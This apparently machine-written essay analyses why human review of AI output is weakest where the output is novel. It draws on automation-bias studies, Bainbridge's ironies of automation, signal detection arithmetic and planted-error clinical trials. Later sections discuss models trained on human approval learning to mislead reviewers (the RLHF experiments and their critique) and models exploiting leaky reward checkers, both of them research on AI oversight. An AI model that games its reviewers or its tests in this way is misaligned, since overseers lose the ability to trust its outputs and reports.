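# Why human review of AI output works least where the output is most valuable

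## What a reviewer of AI output is asked to do

In human review of AI output, a reviewer must accept, change or reject what an AI system produces before anyone uses it. A radiologist who signs off a computer's reading of a scan is a reviewer, and so is a programmer who approves code that a language model wrote. The European Union's AI Act requires effective human oversight as a main safeguard against risk (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026, *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*). The hope is that reviewers will keep the system's right answers and stop the wrong ones. But an answer is worth most to reviewers when it tells them something they did not know, which is also when they are least able to tell from their own knowledge that it is wrong.

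### The four combinations

A family doctor, for example, may be reading an electrocardiogram, a tracing of the heart's electrical activity. The recorder's software has added a diagnosis of atrial fibrillation, an irregular rhythm that raises the risk of stroke. Doctors often treat it with anticoagulants, drugs that thin the blood and can cause bleeding. Such software is older and simpler than current AI, but the doctor is in the same position as someone reviewing AI output. The software's diagnosis may be right or wrong, and so may the one the doctor would have made alone.

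| | Doctor alone would have been right | Doctor alone would have been wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Software right** | Both right: review changes nothing | Added answer |
| **Software wrong** | Correctable error | Both wrong: the doctor has no better answer to offer |

An added answer is a case in which the system is right and the reviewer's own answer would have been wrong. A correctable error is a case in which the system is wrong and the reviewer's own answer would have been right. Added answers are the reason to buy diagnostic software, and correctable errors are the reason to keep a doctor reviewing it. An override occurs when the doctor replaces the software's diagnosis with another. It repairs a correctable error, but if the software was right, the override is a wrongful rejection and the patient loses a correct diagnosis.

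The difficulty of the doctor's task also depends on the output's novelty and checkability. Novelty is how far an output differs from what the reviewer already knew or would have produced, so a diagnosis that is obvious to a cardiologist may be new to a family doctor. Checkability is how easily and reliably the reviewer can tell a wrong output from a right one, given their knowledge, time and tools. A doctor who reads heart rhythms well can check the software in a minute, but could do little except wait to check a forecast that the patient will develop fibrillation in five years' time.

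In the Swedish primary care study *Erroneous computer-based interpretations of atrial fibrillation and atrial flutter*, software had diagnosed one of those two rhythms in 988 patients and was wrong in 89 of them. Doctors left 36 of the errors uncorrected, and 12 patients received anticoagulants inappropriately as a result. Nobody had asked the doctors for their own reading first, so the patient records cannot show how many of the 36 errors the doctors could have corrected, or how many of the 899 correct diagnoses they would have missed on their own.

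Experimenters get round this by asking for an answer before they show the advice. Even then, *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) notes that initial agreement between the person and the AI isn't evidence of reliance, because the person may simply be sticking to their own view, so the informative cases are the disagreements. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) pooled ten datasets with more than 41,000 decisions, by people including dermatologists judging skin lesions and participants judging whether a video was a deepfake. The AI was right 77% of the time. Added answers made up 21% of all cases and correctable errors 13%. The person and the AI were both right in roughly 56% of cases and both wrong in 10%. People kept their own right answer in 80% of correctable errors but took up only 34% of added answers, so about two thirds of the added answers ended as wrongful rejections.

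### Automation bias

The Swedish doctors erred by accepting too much. Psychologists call this automation bias, the tendency to trust an automated system despite evidence that it is wrong. It can lead to commission errors, in which a person acts on the system's wrong advice, and omission errors, in which a person misses a problem because the system didn't flag it.

Much of the early evidence comes from cockpit simulations in the 1990s, which the psychologist Linda Skitka describes in *Automation*, a final report to NASA. Eighty students each completed eight short "flights" on a computer. They used a joystick to keep a symbol aligned with a moving target while watching gauges and a map for events that required them to press a button. Half of them also had an automated aid that announced the events and recommended a response. Of the 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong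 instruction on another six. The experimenters had told participants that the aid could make mistakes and that the gauges and map were always accurate.

Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events (41%), compared with 0.18 (3%) for students without it. Those with the aid also followed 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, about 65%, even though instruments on the same screen contradicted them. Yet the aid improved the overall score, from about 84 correct responses in 100 to about 89. Excessive faith in the machine does not seem to explain these errors, since participants guessed that the aid announced about 81% of events when it actually announced 94%.

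Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes a related simulation in which professional pilots did no better. The experimenters reminded the pilots that five other indicators of an engine fire were available, then triggered a false fire message. Virtually all the pilots shut down an engine, though they answered in a questionnaire afterwards that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire. In the medical experiment *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, participants missed prescribing errors when no alert appeared and acted on alerts that were clinically wrong. Correct alerts sharply reduced errors, as they did in the cockpit.

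Skitka used written scenarios set in an aircraft, a car and a nuclear plant to test whether these people had looked at the other evidence and discounted it or had never looked. Participants saw the computer's recommendation and the gauge readings side by side, with the reliability of each stated as a percentage. The preference for the computer disappeared, and in the aircraft scenario people followed whichever source was more reliable. Skitka concluded that automation bias is mostly a failure to seek out other information. The inference is indirect, because reading a scenario is very different from working in a busy cockpit, but it fits the review by Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, which found complacency in situations where other tasks compete for the operator's attention.

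Asking people to look harder had little effect in another of Skitka's experiments, which used the same flight task. Neither adding a second crew member nor printing the word "Verify" beside each instruction affected either kind of error. Training that described the two errors and how to avoid them reduced the number of wrong instructions people followed from 3.84 to 2.59 out of six, but did not change the number of omissions.

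These experiments are a reason not to blame novelty for too much. A needle in a red zone is about as easy to check as anything can be. The gauges were an independent check, meaning a test whose result doesn't depend on the reviewer's prior opinion or the AI's own account, yet people still followed the aid. So review can fail because the reviewer doesn't look, even when nothing is novel. Novelty threatens a different failure, in which the reviewer looks and still can't tell. The two may well compound each other. *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025) cites an earlier review by Lyell and Coiera for the finding that the harder an automated system is to verify, the more likely people are to trust it unduly.

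### Bainbridge's irony

Lisanne Bainbridge argued in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that monitoring an automated system erodes the skills a reviewer needs. She was writing about chemical plants and flight decks, where designers automate whatever they can and leave the operator to watch the machine and take over when it fails. Physical skills deteriorate without use, and people retrieve knowledge efficiently only if they use it often. After years of monitoring, even an experienced operator may therefore be out of practice when a fault occurs and the unusual situation calls for more skill than normal. Bainbridge suspected that the first automated plants relied on the skills of former manual operators, which their successors would never acquire.

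Watching is also hard in itself. Bainbridge cited vigilance studies in which even highly motivated people could not maintain effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little was happening. Making operators keep a log does not solve this, because people can write numbers down without noticing what they are.

Bainbridge's second argument applies even to operators whose skills have not faded. The company installed the computer because it does the job better than the operator, then asked the operator to monitor whether it is working properly. Bainbridge asked whose decision should stand when the two differ, if human judgement was not adequate for the decision. Bainbridge called the monitor's job "an impossible task". At most, the operator can judge whether the computer's decisions look acceptable in a general way.

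Practice can in principle fix the first problem, and Bainbridge recommended regular periods of manual control or simulator work. More practice does not fix the second problem as long as the machine remains the better judge. But the second problem depends on the assumption that a person who could not have produced an answer cannot check it either. That is true when a control computer weighs many variables in real time, but much less so when someone can check a long calculation by substituting the result back into the equation.

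Mitchell and colleagues extend the argument to AI agents, systems that take many steps on a user's behalf with little supervision. They argue that users approve one request after another until they stop reading them, and that the material they would need to read arrives faster than they can absorb it. Their position paper draws much of its support from studies of other kinds of automation. Its claim that extended use erodes the skills needed for oversight applies the first strand of Bainbridge's argument to office work and programming.

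### Better judgement or readier rejection

An obvious remedy for reviewers who accept too much is to make them more suspicious. Whether this helps depends on a distinction that a count of caught errors doesn't show. Suppose a system produces 100 outputs, 80 right and 20 wrong.

| Reviewer | Wrong outputs rejected (of 20) | Right outputs rejected (of 80) | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A reviewer at the start | 10 | 8 | 1.3 |
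| The same reviewer, now stricter | 15 | 22 | 1.3 |
| A reviewer who judges better | 15 | 8 | 2.0 |

A manager who counts only the errors caught sees the same improvement in the last two rows, from 10 to 15. But the stricter reviewer also made 14 more wrongful rejections, while the better judge made no additional ones.

The last column comes from signal detection theory, which Benk and Miller (2026) use in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* to study decisions made with AI support. Let H be the share of wrong outputs that the reviewer rejects and F the share of right outputs rejected. Sensitivity, the ability to tell wrong outputs from right ones, is d′ = Z(H) − Z(F), where Z converts a share into a position on the standard normal curve. The threshold for rejecting is c = −½[Z(H) + Z(F)]. Becoming stricter lowers c, here from about 0.6 to about zero, without changing d′. A reviewer who decides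 by coin toss will catch half of the errors with a d′ of zero, so H means little without F. Researchers who write about "appropriate reliance" are referring to sensitivity. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) defines the term to include both telling correct advice from incorrect and acting on the difference.

Reviewers can be very poor at telling right AI output from wrong. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) had 240 people judge used-car prices with advice from an AI that was right 75% of the time. Participants overrode right advice in 20.8% of all trials and wrong advice in 9.7%. Since the AI gave right advice three times as often as wrong, this means they overrode 28% of the right advice and 39% of the wrong. That gives a d′ of about 0.3, only slightly better than chance.

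Some participants also saw the AI's separate conclusions from the photographs and the specifications, with a written explanation of each. They followed right advice more often than people who saw only the overall verdict (77% against 68%), but overrode wrong advice less often (35% against 44%). Their accuracy was still higher (67% against 62%) because the AI was usually right and they agreed with it more. A company that tested this display on accuracy alone would conclude that it had improved review, even though reviewers were accepting more of the AI's errors.

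Benk and Miller found a similar shift in a word puzzle, where 290 people judged whether a set of 16 words contained a given theme. Recommendations from an AI with 70% accuracy lowered the amount of evidence people needed before answering yes, but did not significantly change their sensitivity or overall accuracy. Participants who knew more about the task had higher sensitivity, but their knowledge did not predict how much evidence they needed.

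### Two questions for the evidence

The distinction also changes how to read the figures from Berger and colleagues. People kept a right answer against wrong advice 80% of the time but, by the same calculation, also kept a wrong answer against right advice 66% of the time. Most of what looks like error detection in the first figure was therefore attachment to a first answer, whether or not it was correct. And when the person and the AI made the same mistake, there was no disagreement to prompt a second look.

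Two questions remain. The first is whether review weakens as novelty rises. Answering it requires comparing how often reviewers catch errors and how often they wrongly reject output, on both familiar and unfamiliar material. It also requires separating reviewers who could not tell whether the output was right from those who did not look. The second question is whether reviewers mainly catch errors they already suspected. A reviewer who already has a different answer in mind needs only to notice that the AI's doesn't match. To test what happens when reviewers have no such answer and no particular reason to doubt, researchers can use planted errors, which are known mistakes inserted to see who notices.

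## Why useful output tends to be hard to check

### When review beats the AI alone

People who stick to their first answer correct some of an AI's errors and reject some of its right answers. Whether they do better than they would by accepting everything depends on how well they tell the two apart and how often the AI is right.

Suppose that 100 outputs include C correctable errors and D added answers. The reviewer overrides a share h of the correctable errors and a share f of the added answers. Overriding a correctable error gains a right answer and overriding an added answer loses one, so the effect of review, compared with using the AI alone, is:

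net gain = Ch − Df

The remaining outputs make no difference, because there is nothing to override when the reviewer and the AI agree, and an override only swaps one error for another when they give different wrong answers. Review therefore beats the AI alone only if h/f is greater than D/C. Here h and f cover only the disagreements in which either the reviewer or the AI is right, whereas the earlier H and F covered all wrong and all right outputs. *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) calls h "relative self-reliance" and 1 − f "relative AI reliance", terms borrowed from Schemmer and colleagues.

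An organisation rarely knows what its reviewers would have answered alone, so it usually can't count C and D. *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2023) gives a version for yes-or-no decisions that doesn't need those counts. The AI's accuracy is the share of cases in which the reviewer keeps a right output plus the share in which the reviewer overrides a right output. The final accuracy is the share in which the reviewer keeps a right output plus the share in which the reviewer overrides a wrong one. The final accuracy minus the AI's accuracy is therefore the share of cases in which the reviewer overrides a wrong output minus the share in which the reviewer overrides a right one. Anyone who later learns the true answers can calculate this difference from ordinary records.

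The table shows one reviewer paired with two AIs. Working alone, the reviewer would be right 70% of the time. When reviewing AI output, the reviewer overrides 60% of correctable errors and 30% of added answers.

| Per 100 outputs | AI right on 70 | AI right on 95 |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 55 | 68 |
| Correctable errors (C) | 15 | 2 |
| Added answers (D) | 15 | 27 |
| Both wrong | 15 | 3 |
| Errors corrected (h = 0.6) | 9 | 1.2 |
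| Right answers lost (f = 0.3) | 4.5 | 8.1 |
| Net gain from review | +4.5 | −6.9 |
| Right after review | 74.5 | 88.1 |

The reviewer's h/f is 2 in both columns, which is above the weaker AI's D/C of 1 but far below the stronger AI's 13.5. With the stronger AI, catching more errors hardly helps, because only two are correctable, and a reviewer who corrected both would still lose 6.1 right answers overall. To break even while still catching 60% of the correctable errors, the reviewer would have to cut f from 30% to about 4%, which means raising d′ on these disagreements from about 0.8 to about 2.0. If d′ stayed the same, the reviewer could break even only by overriding so rarely that they corrected fewer than one in 250 correctable errors.

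The same pattern holds for other numbers. D − C always equals the AI's accuracy minus the reviewer's, because the questions both get right cancel out. C can never exceed the number of errors the AI makes, so if the AI improves while the reviewer stays the same, C shrinks towards zero. D approaches the number of questions the reviewer would get wrong alone, so D/C grows without limit.

So far we have given every answer equal weight. If correcting an error is worth v times as much as keeping a right answer, review is worthwhile when vCh exceeds Df. For the stronger AI, 1.2v must exceed 8.1, so v must be above 6.75. A hospital might well set v that high for a system that recommends drug doses, if a wrong dose could kill and rejecting a right one usually meant giving a slightly less effective dose. A shop that has staff review AI-written product descriptions probably would not. The reviewer's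 salary and the delay raise the threshold.

By the same formula, people in the ten datasets that Berger and colleagues pooled got about 3.5 fewer answers right per 100 than if they had followed the AI every time, although they still did better than they would have alone. The loss was larger in the used-car experiment by Mishra and colleagues, where overrides lowered accuracy by 11 points. They also cite a meta-analysis of 106 experiments in which people and AI together did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. That average covers many tasks and doesn't rule out a gain where reviewers know more than the AI.

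### When prior knowledge is the only test

Under the formula, a reviewer who caught 90% of correctable errors and rejected only 1% of added answers would improve even the 95% AI. The pessimistic conclusion also requires assuming that reviewers can check answers only against what they already know.

A reviewer who can only compare the AI's answer with their own can't tell an added answer from a correctable error, because the AI's answer differs from theirs in both cases. They therefore override both at the same rate, so h = f and the net gain is h(C − D), which is −h times the AI's lead in accuracy over the reviewer. Review then does harm whenever the AI is more accurate than the reviewer, and the harm grows with the AI's lead.

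People are more confident in some answers than others, which is why h can exceed f. That confidence is still a form of prior knowledge, and is likely to be a poor guide when the subject is new to the reviewer. The reviewer can also consider the AI's record. When the reviewer in the table disagrees with the weaker AI, each is right half the time, but in disagreements with the stronger AI, the AI is right in 27 cases out of 29. A reviewer who knew this and had nothing else to go on would do best to accept all of the stronger AI's answers, which would make the review pointless.

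People may struggle to correct an AI's mistakes even when they are sent only the cases where it is unsure, which are more often wrong. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) covers 122 such questions, and the AI got 76 of them wrong. When participants saw the model's two best candidate answers, 77% adopted its suggestion if it was right, and 61% adopted it if it was wrong. Seeing these answers raised accuracy by 17 points on questions the AI got right, but did not significantly raise it on the others. Participants who rejected a wrong suggestion were right only 29% of the time. Evidently, neither the person nor the AI could answer many of these questions, so spotting the error did not lead to a correct answer.

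The table also assumes that h and f stay the same as the AI improves, which may be too generous. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, had 15 language models, all since overtaken, solve about 4,400 problems in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning, then judge one another's solutions without an answer key. The models caught far fewer errors when the solver was strong than when it was weak. On harder problems they also rejected more right solutions, but they weren't consistently worse at catching wrong ones. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of faulty automated checking, reports that the share of wrong answers one AI checker rejected fell from 68% to 17% as the solver got stronger. The same checker rejected 0.6% of right answers to the easiest quarter of problems and 49% of right answers to the hardest quarter. The checkers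 in both papers were models, not people, but the assumption covers their situation because they had only their own ability to rely on.

Much work is easier to check than to produce. Zhou and colleagues give the example of factorisation, where finding the prime factors of a large number is hard but multiplying them together to check is trivial. In some optimisation problems, a short certificate shows that a solution is the best possible, however long it took to find. A machine-checked proof works in a similar way. But checking is not always easier. *A Mathematical Theory of Discursive Networks* (2025) ties this advantage to cases where a false claim breaks a rule of syntax or arithmetic, conflicts with a cited source or fails a formal specification. AI systems that check their own work do best with outside evidence or tools, and without them self-correction can make the results worse.

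An AI's explanation helps only if it gives the reviewer something to test. In the used-car experiment, the written explanations described how the AI had reached its view of the price but added no evidence about the car. Mishra and colleagues suggest this as a possible reason the explanations did not help people tell right advice from wrong.

### Goods that the buyer cannot judge

Buyers face the same difficulty in ordinary trade. In *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (1973), Michael Darby and Edi Karni used the term "credence qualities" for qualities of a good that a buyer can't easily judge even after buying it. One of their examples was the removal of an appendix. The patient recovers the same way whether the organ was diseased or healthy, so the recovery doesn't show whether the operation was necessary. By contrast, a buyer learns how good a tin of fish is by eating it.

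A patient goes to a surgeon because the surgeon knows more, and for the same reason cannot tell whether the surgeon's advice was sound. A company is in the same position when it asks an AI system for a legal analysis that nobody on its staff could have written. If the analysis is never tested in court, the company may never find out whether it was right. A specialist lawyer could judge the same analysis in an afternoon, so whether something is a credence good depends on the buyer, just as novelty depends on the reviewer. The parallel is imperfect because Darby and Karni were concerned with fraud, in which the seller knows the work was unnecessary. An AI system can give bad advice without anyone knowing it is bad, so penalties for dishonesty would not solve the problem.

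Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, model a similar difficulty across the whole economy. They compare the cost of automating a task with the cost of verifying the result. Automation gets cheaper as computing power and accumulated knowledge grow, while the cost of verification depends on human time and experience, and on how long the consequences take to show. They call the gap between what AI agents can do and what people can afford to verify the "Measurability Gap", and they argue that it is widening. As it widens, more tasks fall into what they call the "Runaway Risk Zone", where automation is cheap and verification is unaffordable. Firms still have a reason to automate these tasks, because they keep the gains while others bear much of the risk. Measured output rises, but some of it meets the chosen target without doing what anyone wanted.

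The model also accounts for the fact that plenty of useful AI output is easy to check. Catalini and colleagues point out that the first widely used products were chat, images and short pieces of code, which people can judge in seconds. In the model, people adopt these easily checked uses first, and competition then draws firms towards longer tasks with higher stakes, where checking costs more.

Catalini and colleagues expect the supply of capable reviewers to shrink at the same time. Junior staff learn by doing routine work, so automating that work removes the training that used to produce senior reviewers. Bainbridge had the same worry about the successors to the first operators of automated plants. Senior experts also help train their own replacements when they turn their knowledge into training data.

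These results come from a theoretical model and depend heavily on the assumption that human time limits verification. Where a computer can run the check, verification may become easier along with production. Catalini and colleagues doubt that using one AI to review another would help in the same way, because the two may share blind spots and create false confidence.

### Errors that survive review

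The arguments so far treat the AI's errors as fixed, but *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, UK AI Security Institute, 2026) argues that human review can change which errors an AI makes. The paper examines the plan to have AI agents do alignment research, which aims to make AI systems behave as people intend. Much of that research consists of what the paper calls hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks, which lack clear criteria for success and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. One example is deciding how much a laboratory test reveals about a model's behaviour after release. If developers train AI agents on human approval of such work, the paper argues, the remaining errors will be concentrated among those that reviewers are least likely to catch.

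A simple example shows how this could happen. Suppose an AI makes three types of error equally often, and reviewers catch 90% of the obvious ones, 50% of the subtle ones and 5% of the hidden ones.

| Type of error | Share caught | At the start | After one review | After two reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obvious | 90% | 100 | 10 | 1 |
| Subtle | 50% | 100 | 50 | 25 |
| Hidden | 5% | 100 | 95 | 90 |
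| Total | | 300 | 155 | 116 |
| Hidden errors as a share of the total | | 33% | 61% | 78% |

The first review catches 48% of the errors. A second, by equally skilled reviewers with the same blind spots, catches only 25% of what is left, and a third would catch about 15% of what remains after that. Most of the remaining errors are ones these reviewers can hardly see, so a manager might mistake the falling catch rate for a sign that the work is nearly clean. Reviewers with different blind spots would do much better. If they did the second review and caught 90% of the 95 hidden errors, fewer than 10 of those would remain.

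The filter still reduces the total number of errors from 300 to 116, and even the number of hidden errors falls slightly. Training on approval also discourages whatever reviewers reject, but unlike the filter, it changes what the model later produces. The selection argument therefore has a weak and a strong form. In the weak form, the errors left after training are mostly ones that reviewers miss, though there may be fewer of them than before. In the strong form, the model learns that hidden errors win approval and makes more of them. The arithmetic supports only the weak form, and the strong form needs evidence from training.

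### Whether models learn to win approval instead of being right

The best-known experiment on this, now mainly of historical interest, is reported in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024). It tested whether reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) makes a model's wrong outputs harder for people to detect. In RLHF, people rate a model's outputs, a second model learns to predict the ratings, and developers train the first model to score well on those predictions. The experiment used two small models. One read a long story, chose between two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. The other wrote Python programs to solve algorithmic problems.

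Wen and colleagues trained the first model with two different rewards, one based on predicted human verdicts on such arguments and the other on general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a public site where users compare chatbots. They rewarded the second model when a program passed its two easiest tests, because a pilot study had shown that people checking programs mostly wrote two or three simple tests. Then 35 freelancers had three minutes to judge each story answer, and ten engineering and computer science students had ten minutes to judge each program. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts.

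After training, people approved the outputs more often, by 6 to 14 percentage points across the three set-ups, but the outputs were barely more correct. On problems the model got wrong both before and after training, the share of outputs people accepted rose from 41% to 65% with the predicted verdicts, from 47% to 70% with the general preferences and from 30% to 48% for programs.

The student judges spent slightly longer on the programs written after training and ran slightly more tests, so they were checking the code but still couldn't tell whether it was right. Before training, wrong programs typically failed the first test a student wrote. After training, some passed every test, and the code was harder to read, with fewer separate functions and more complicated logic. Models trained instead on true correctness misled people far less often when they were wrong, which suggests that the cause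 was the reward rather than training in general.

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*) later found serious problems in the code behind the story experiment. The code had cut the stories so short during training that, by their estimate, about 87% of the examples no longer contained enough information to settle the question. The model that supplied the reward was never given the story, so it could not reward answers for being correct. Training could therefore improve little except how persuasively the model argued. When Chandna and colleagues reran the general-preference version with full stories and a newer model, accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, compared with about 50% after training in the original.

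The rerun does not settle the matter either. It covered only one of the three set-ups, and nobody repeated the tests with human judges. When Chandna and colleagues went back to the shortened stories but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed close to chance, but the original pattern of rising reward and falling accuracy did not return. The missing text therefore can't be the whole explanation. The programming experiment had milder versions of the same faults, but Chandna and colleagues write in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF?*, another version of the critique, that they would be somewhat surprised if these explained most of that result. Wen's team replied there that shortening inputs is common, and that they had deliberately withheld the story because real reviewers have no time to check long documents.

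Both sides accept that rewarding approval creates an incentive to mislead, but they disagree about how strongly ordinary training produces the effect. The experiment is best read as showing what can happen when nobody in the training loop can tell a right answer from a wrong one. That situation is unlike training with the full text available, but it is fairly close to the hard-to-supervise tasks that worry Bowkis and colleagues.

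Later work has mostly studied automated checkers, which researchers can run thousands of times. Gupta and Joshi conclude in their survey that how often a checker errs matters less than whether the model can find the errors and trigger them repeatedly. In one study, reversing the reward on a random 40% of questions cut a model's final score on a mathematics test only from 76% to 72%. In another, the checker wrongly rewarded any answer that contained the word "python", and accuracy on simple arithmetic tasks ended at 0.6% instead of 86%. When the same kind of loophole worked only half the time, the model did not exploit it. The evidence is narrow, since 44 of the 46 studies that trained a model used a Qwen model.

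This suggests that a reviewer's occasional lapses matter less for training than mistakes the reviewer makes repeatedly on the same kind of output. The hidden errors in the table would be dangerous if a model could produce them reliably, but it would have little to learn from errors that arose by accident in many unrelated ways.

Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, studied blind spots that arose naturally in the tests used to reward a model. Zhang trained two versions of a small coding model on 250 programming tasks. One was rewarded for passing the roughly three tests that came with each task, and the other for passing about a hundred extra ones. The weaker tests led to rewards for 2,821 programs that failed the extra tests. On inspection, about 48% of these programs were actually wrong, and the rest had failed because of faults in the tests.

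The share of such programs was at its long-run level from the first steps of training, and the untrained model already produced the same wrong outputs. Training on the weaker tests inflated the model's score by about 8 points, but on new tasks the two versions differed by only 0.2 points. This fits the weak form of the selection argument, in which training rewards errors the model was already making, but does not support the strong form. The models were very small and trained briefly, so larger models trained for longer might still learn to exploit the gaps in the tests.

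### Other reasons to expect hidden errors

Bowkis and colleagues give further reasons to expect AI errors to escape review, and these would apply even if developers stopped training on approval. AI systems may make mistakes that no human colleague would. In one of their examples, an AI agent designs a test of whether another model is scheming, meaning that it secretly pursues its own goal, and names the file "scheming_test.py". The model under test can read the name and learn what is being tested. Anyone who notices can fix this in seconds, but a reviewer used to human work has little reason to look at the file name. This problem may ease as reviewers learn which mistakes AI systems tend to make, unless each new model makes new ones.

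Useful output is also hard to check because copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten AI-written papers that each offer evidence that a new model is safe. If each paper independently had a one in five chance of being misleading, the chance that all ten misled would be about one in ten million. But if all ten rest on a single assumption that has a one in five chance of being false, the chance that they all mislead is one in five. A reviewer who checked each paper separately might find nothing wrong with any of them. AI agents can also produce papers faster than people can read them, which leaves less time to look for a shared assumption.

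People seem to mistake this sort of agreement for confirmation. In the used-car experiment, the same model judged the photographs and the specifications, and the overall advice was right 75% of the time whether or not the two judgements matched. Yet when participants could see that they matched, they overrode only 25% of the wrong advice, compared with 37.5% when they saw only the overall verdict. Seeing that the two judgements conflicted made no difference. Adding AI reviewers may not help much either. Gupta and Joshi cite a finding that the verdicts of nine leading AI judges carried about as much information as two independent votes.

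The most speculative reason is that more capable systems may defend their conclusions with arguments that people cannot follow, perhaps because they use concepts that no human has. Reviewers would then be unable to test the arguments against what they already know. This need not matter for a mathematical theorem, since a proof checker can verify a proof that nobody understands. But a claim about how a new AI system will behave after release is much harder to put in a form that a computer can check.

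Reviewers do not have to catch every error if later events expose the ones they miss. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through an invisible substance called the aether, and they gave up the idea only after the Michelson–Morley experiment of 1887 and Einstein's theory of 1905. Bowkis and colleagues argue that alignment research cannot rely on this sort of correction, because the event that exposes the error may be the release of a dangerous system. Most AI output carries less risk, and errors in a program or a sales forecast often show up in use. The errors reviewers miss do the most damage when the outcome comes too late to act on or nobody ever observes it.

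## Clinical trials in which the AI was deliberately wrong

When a doctor approves a wrong answer from an AI, nobody may find out until the patient fails to recover, and often not even then. Researchers can measure this sooner by planting errors in an AI's advice and counting how many the doctors catch. But few of these experiments also record what each doctor would have said without the AI, so it is often unclear how many of the missed errors the doctors could have caught on their own.

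### Doctors with training in AI

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, by Qazi and colleagues, reports a randomised trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan, run between June and August 2025. All of them had completed a 20-hour course on language models that included how to evaluate the models' output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six vignettes (short written descriptions of fictitious patients). They could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, which OpenAI has since replaced, or rely on their usual references. The researchers had put deliberate errors into three of the six recommendations for a randomly chosen half of the physicians.

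Three other physicians marked the answers without knowing who had received which advice. The main score covered the list of possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each, and the proposed next steps.

| | Sound advice on all six | Errors in three of the six | Adjusted difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points (−19.7 to −8.3) |
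| Top diagnosis correct | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points (−26.6 to −10.0) |

The adjusted differences are larger than the gaps between the raw averages because they come from a statistical model. They probably still understate the effect of wrong advice. If the averages cover all six vignettes and the errors did no harm on the other three, the drop on the flawed vignettes was about twice as large. For the top diagnosis, that would be a drop of roughly 37 points, with the doctors right on about 54% of those vignettes. NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% of participants in each group consulted ChatGPT, so the effect on those who read a wrong recommendation was presumably larger still.

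The trial doesn't show how many of these errors the doctors could have corrected, because the comparison group had sound advice and nobody worked without AI. If the doctors would have been right on 54% of the flawed vignettes without AI, the bad advice did no net harm; if they would have been right on 80%, it lowered their accuracy by 26 percentage points. The abstract doesn't split the results by experience, which might have helped estimate this. The trial also can't show whether the course helped, because everyone had taken it. A later trial with 72 AI-trained physicians, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tested warning signals as a remedy.

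A simulation with 223 healthcare professionals included an unaided baseline. According to the review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, correct AI support raised the chance of a right decision tenfold (presumably the odds), while incorrect support pushed accuracy significantly below the baseline. The wrong advice must therefore have led some people to make wrong decisions where they would have been right alone.

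### Messages to patients

Doctors can also miss errors when the AI's output is a draft for them to edit. Biro and colleagues gave 20 primary care physicians in the Baltimore–Washington area 18 messages from patients, each with an AI-written reply, and told them to edit the replies as they saw fit before "sending" them. Four of the replies contained factual errors or harmful omissions. PcMed Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* summarises the results, which appeared in *npj Digital Medicine* in 2025. On average, the physicians missed two thirds of the flawed replies, and only one physician dealt with all four.

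Each of the four flawed replies was missed by at least 13 of the 20 physicians, so at most seven caught it. Because physicians caught a third of the flawed replies on average, about six or seven must have caught each one. A single very obscure mistake therefore doesn't explain the poor result. After the experiment, 90% of the physicians agreed that the drafts were trustworthy and 75% that they were safe to use.

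The other physicians may have known enough to fix every error, since all of them were primary care physicians answering the kind of message they get at work, and one did fix everything. But Biro and colleagues did not ask them to write their own replies first. An omission is also hard to spot, because the draft contains nothing false and the reviewer has to think of what is missing. The study's outcome measure leaves out wrongful rejections, so it can't show whether the physicians who caught more errors had better judgement or simply rewrote more.

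### When the AI stops working

In the trials described so far, the AI's advice was wrong in some cases and right in others. An AI system may also get worse over time, for example because a hospital starts using a different scanner. A reviewer could in principle notice the decline even without being sure about any single case.

*Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, published in *npj Digital Medicine* on 13 November 2026, describes an experiment in which 48 physicians classified heart sounds with the help of an AI. The researchers lowered the AI's reliability in steps, from 90% to 60%, then 50% and finally 0%. Neely (2026) reports in *A human in the loop is not a control* that the physicians' accuracy fell from about 81% to about 58%, that only six of them (12.5%) volunteered that the system had got worse, and that only 18 (37.5%)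 said so when the researchers asked them directly.

At the start, the physicians' review introduced more errors than it corrected. If they had accepted every answer from an AI with 90% reliability, they would have been right 90% of the time, nine percentage points more than they were. They must have replaced a right answer with a wrong one in at least nine of every 100 cases, and in more if they also corrected some of the AI's errors.

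In the last block the AI was never right, so every correct classification was an override. The physicians corrected 58% of its errors, although most of them did not report that the system had deteriorated. Even if the 18 who did report it got every case right, the other 30 must still have been right about a third of the time. Apparently people can disagree with a system repeatedly without concluding that it has broken down. Those 30 caught errors where they already had a different answer, but doing so did not make them more suspicious of the system.

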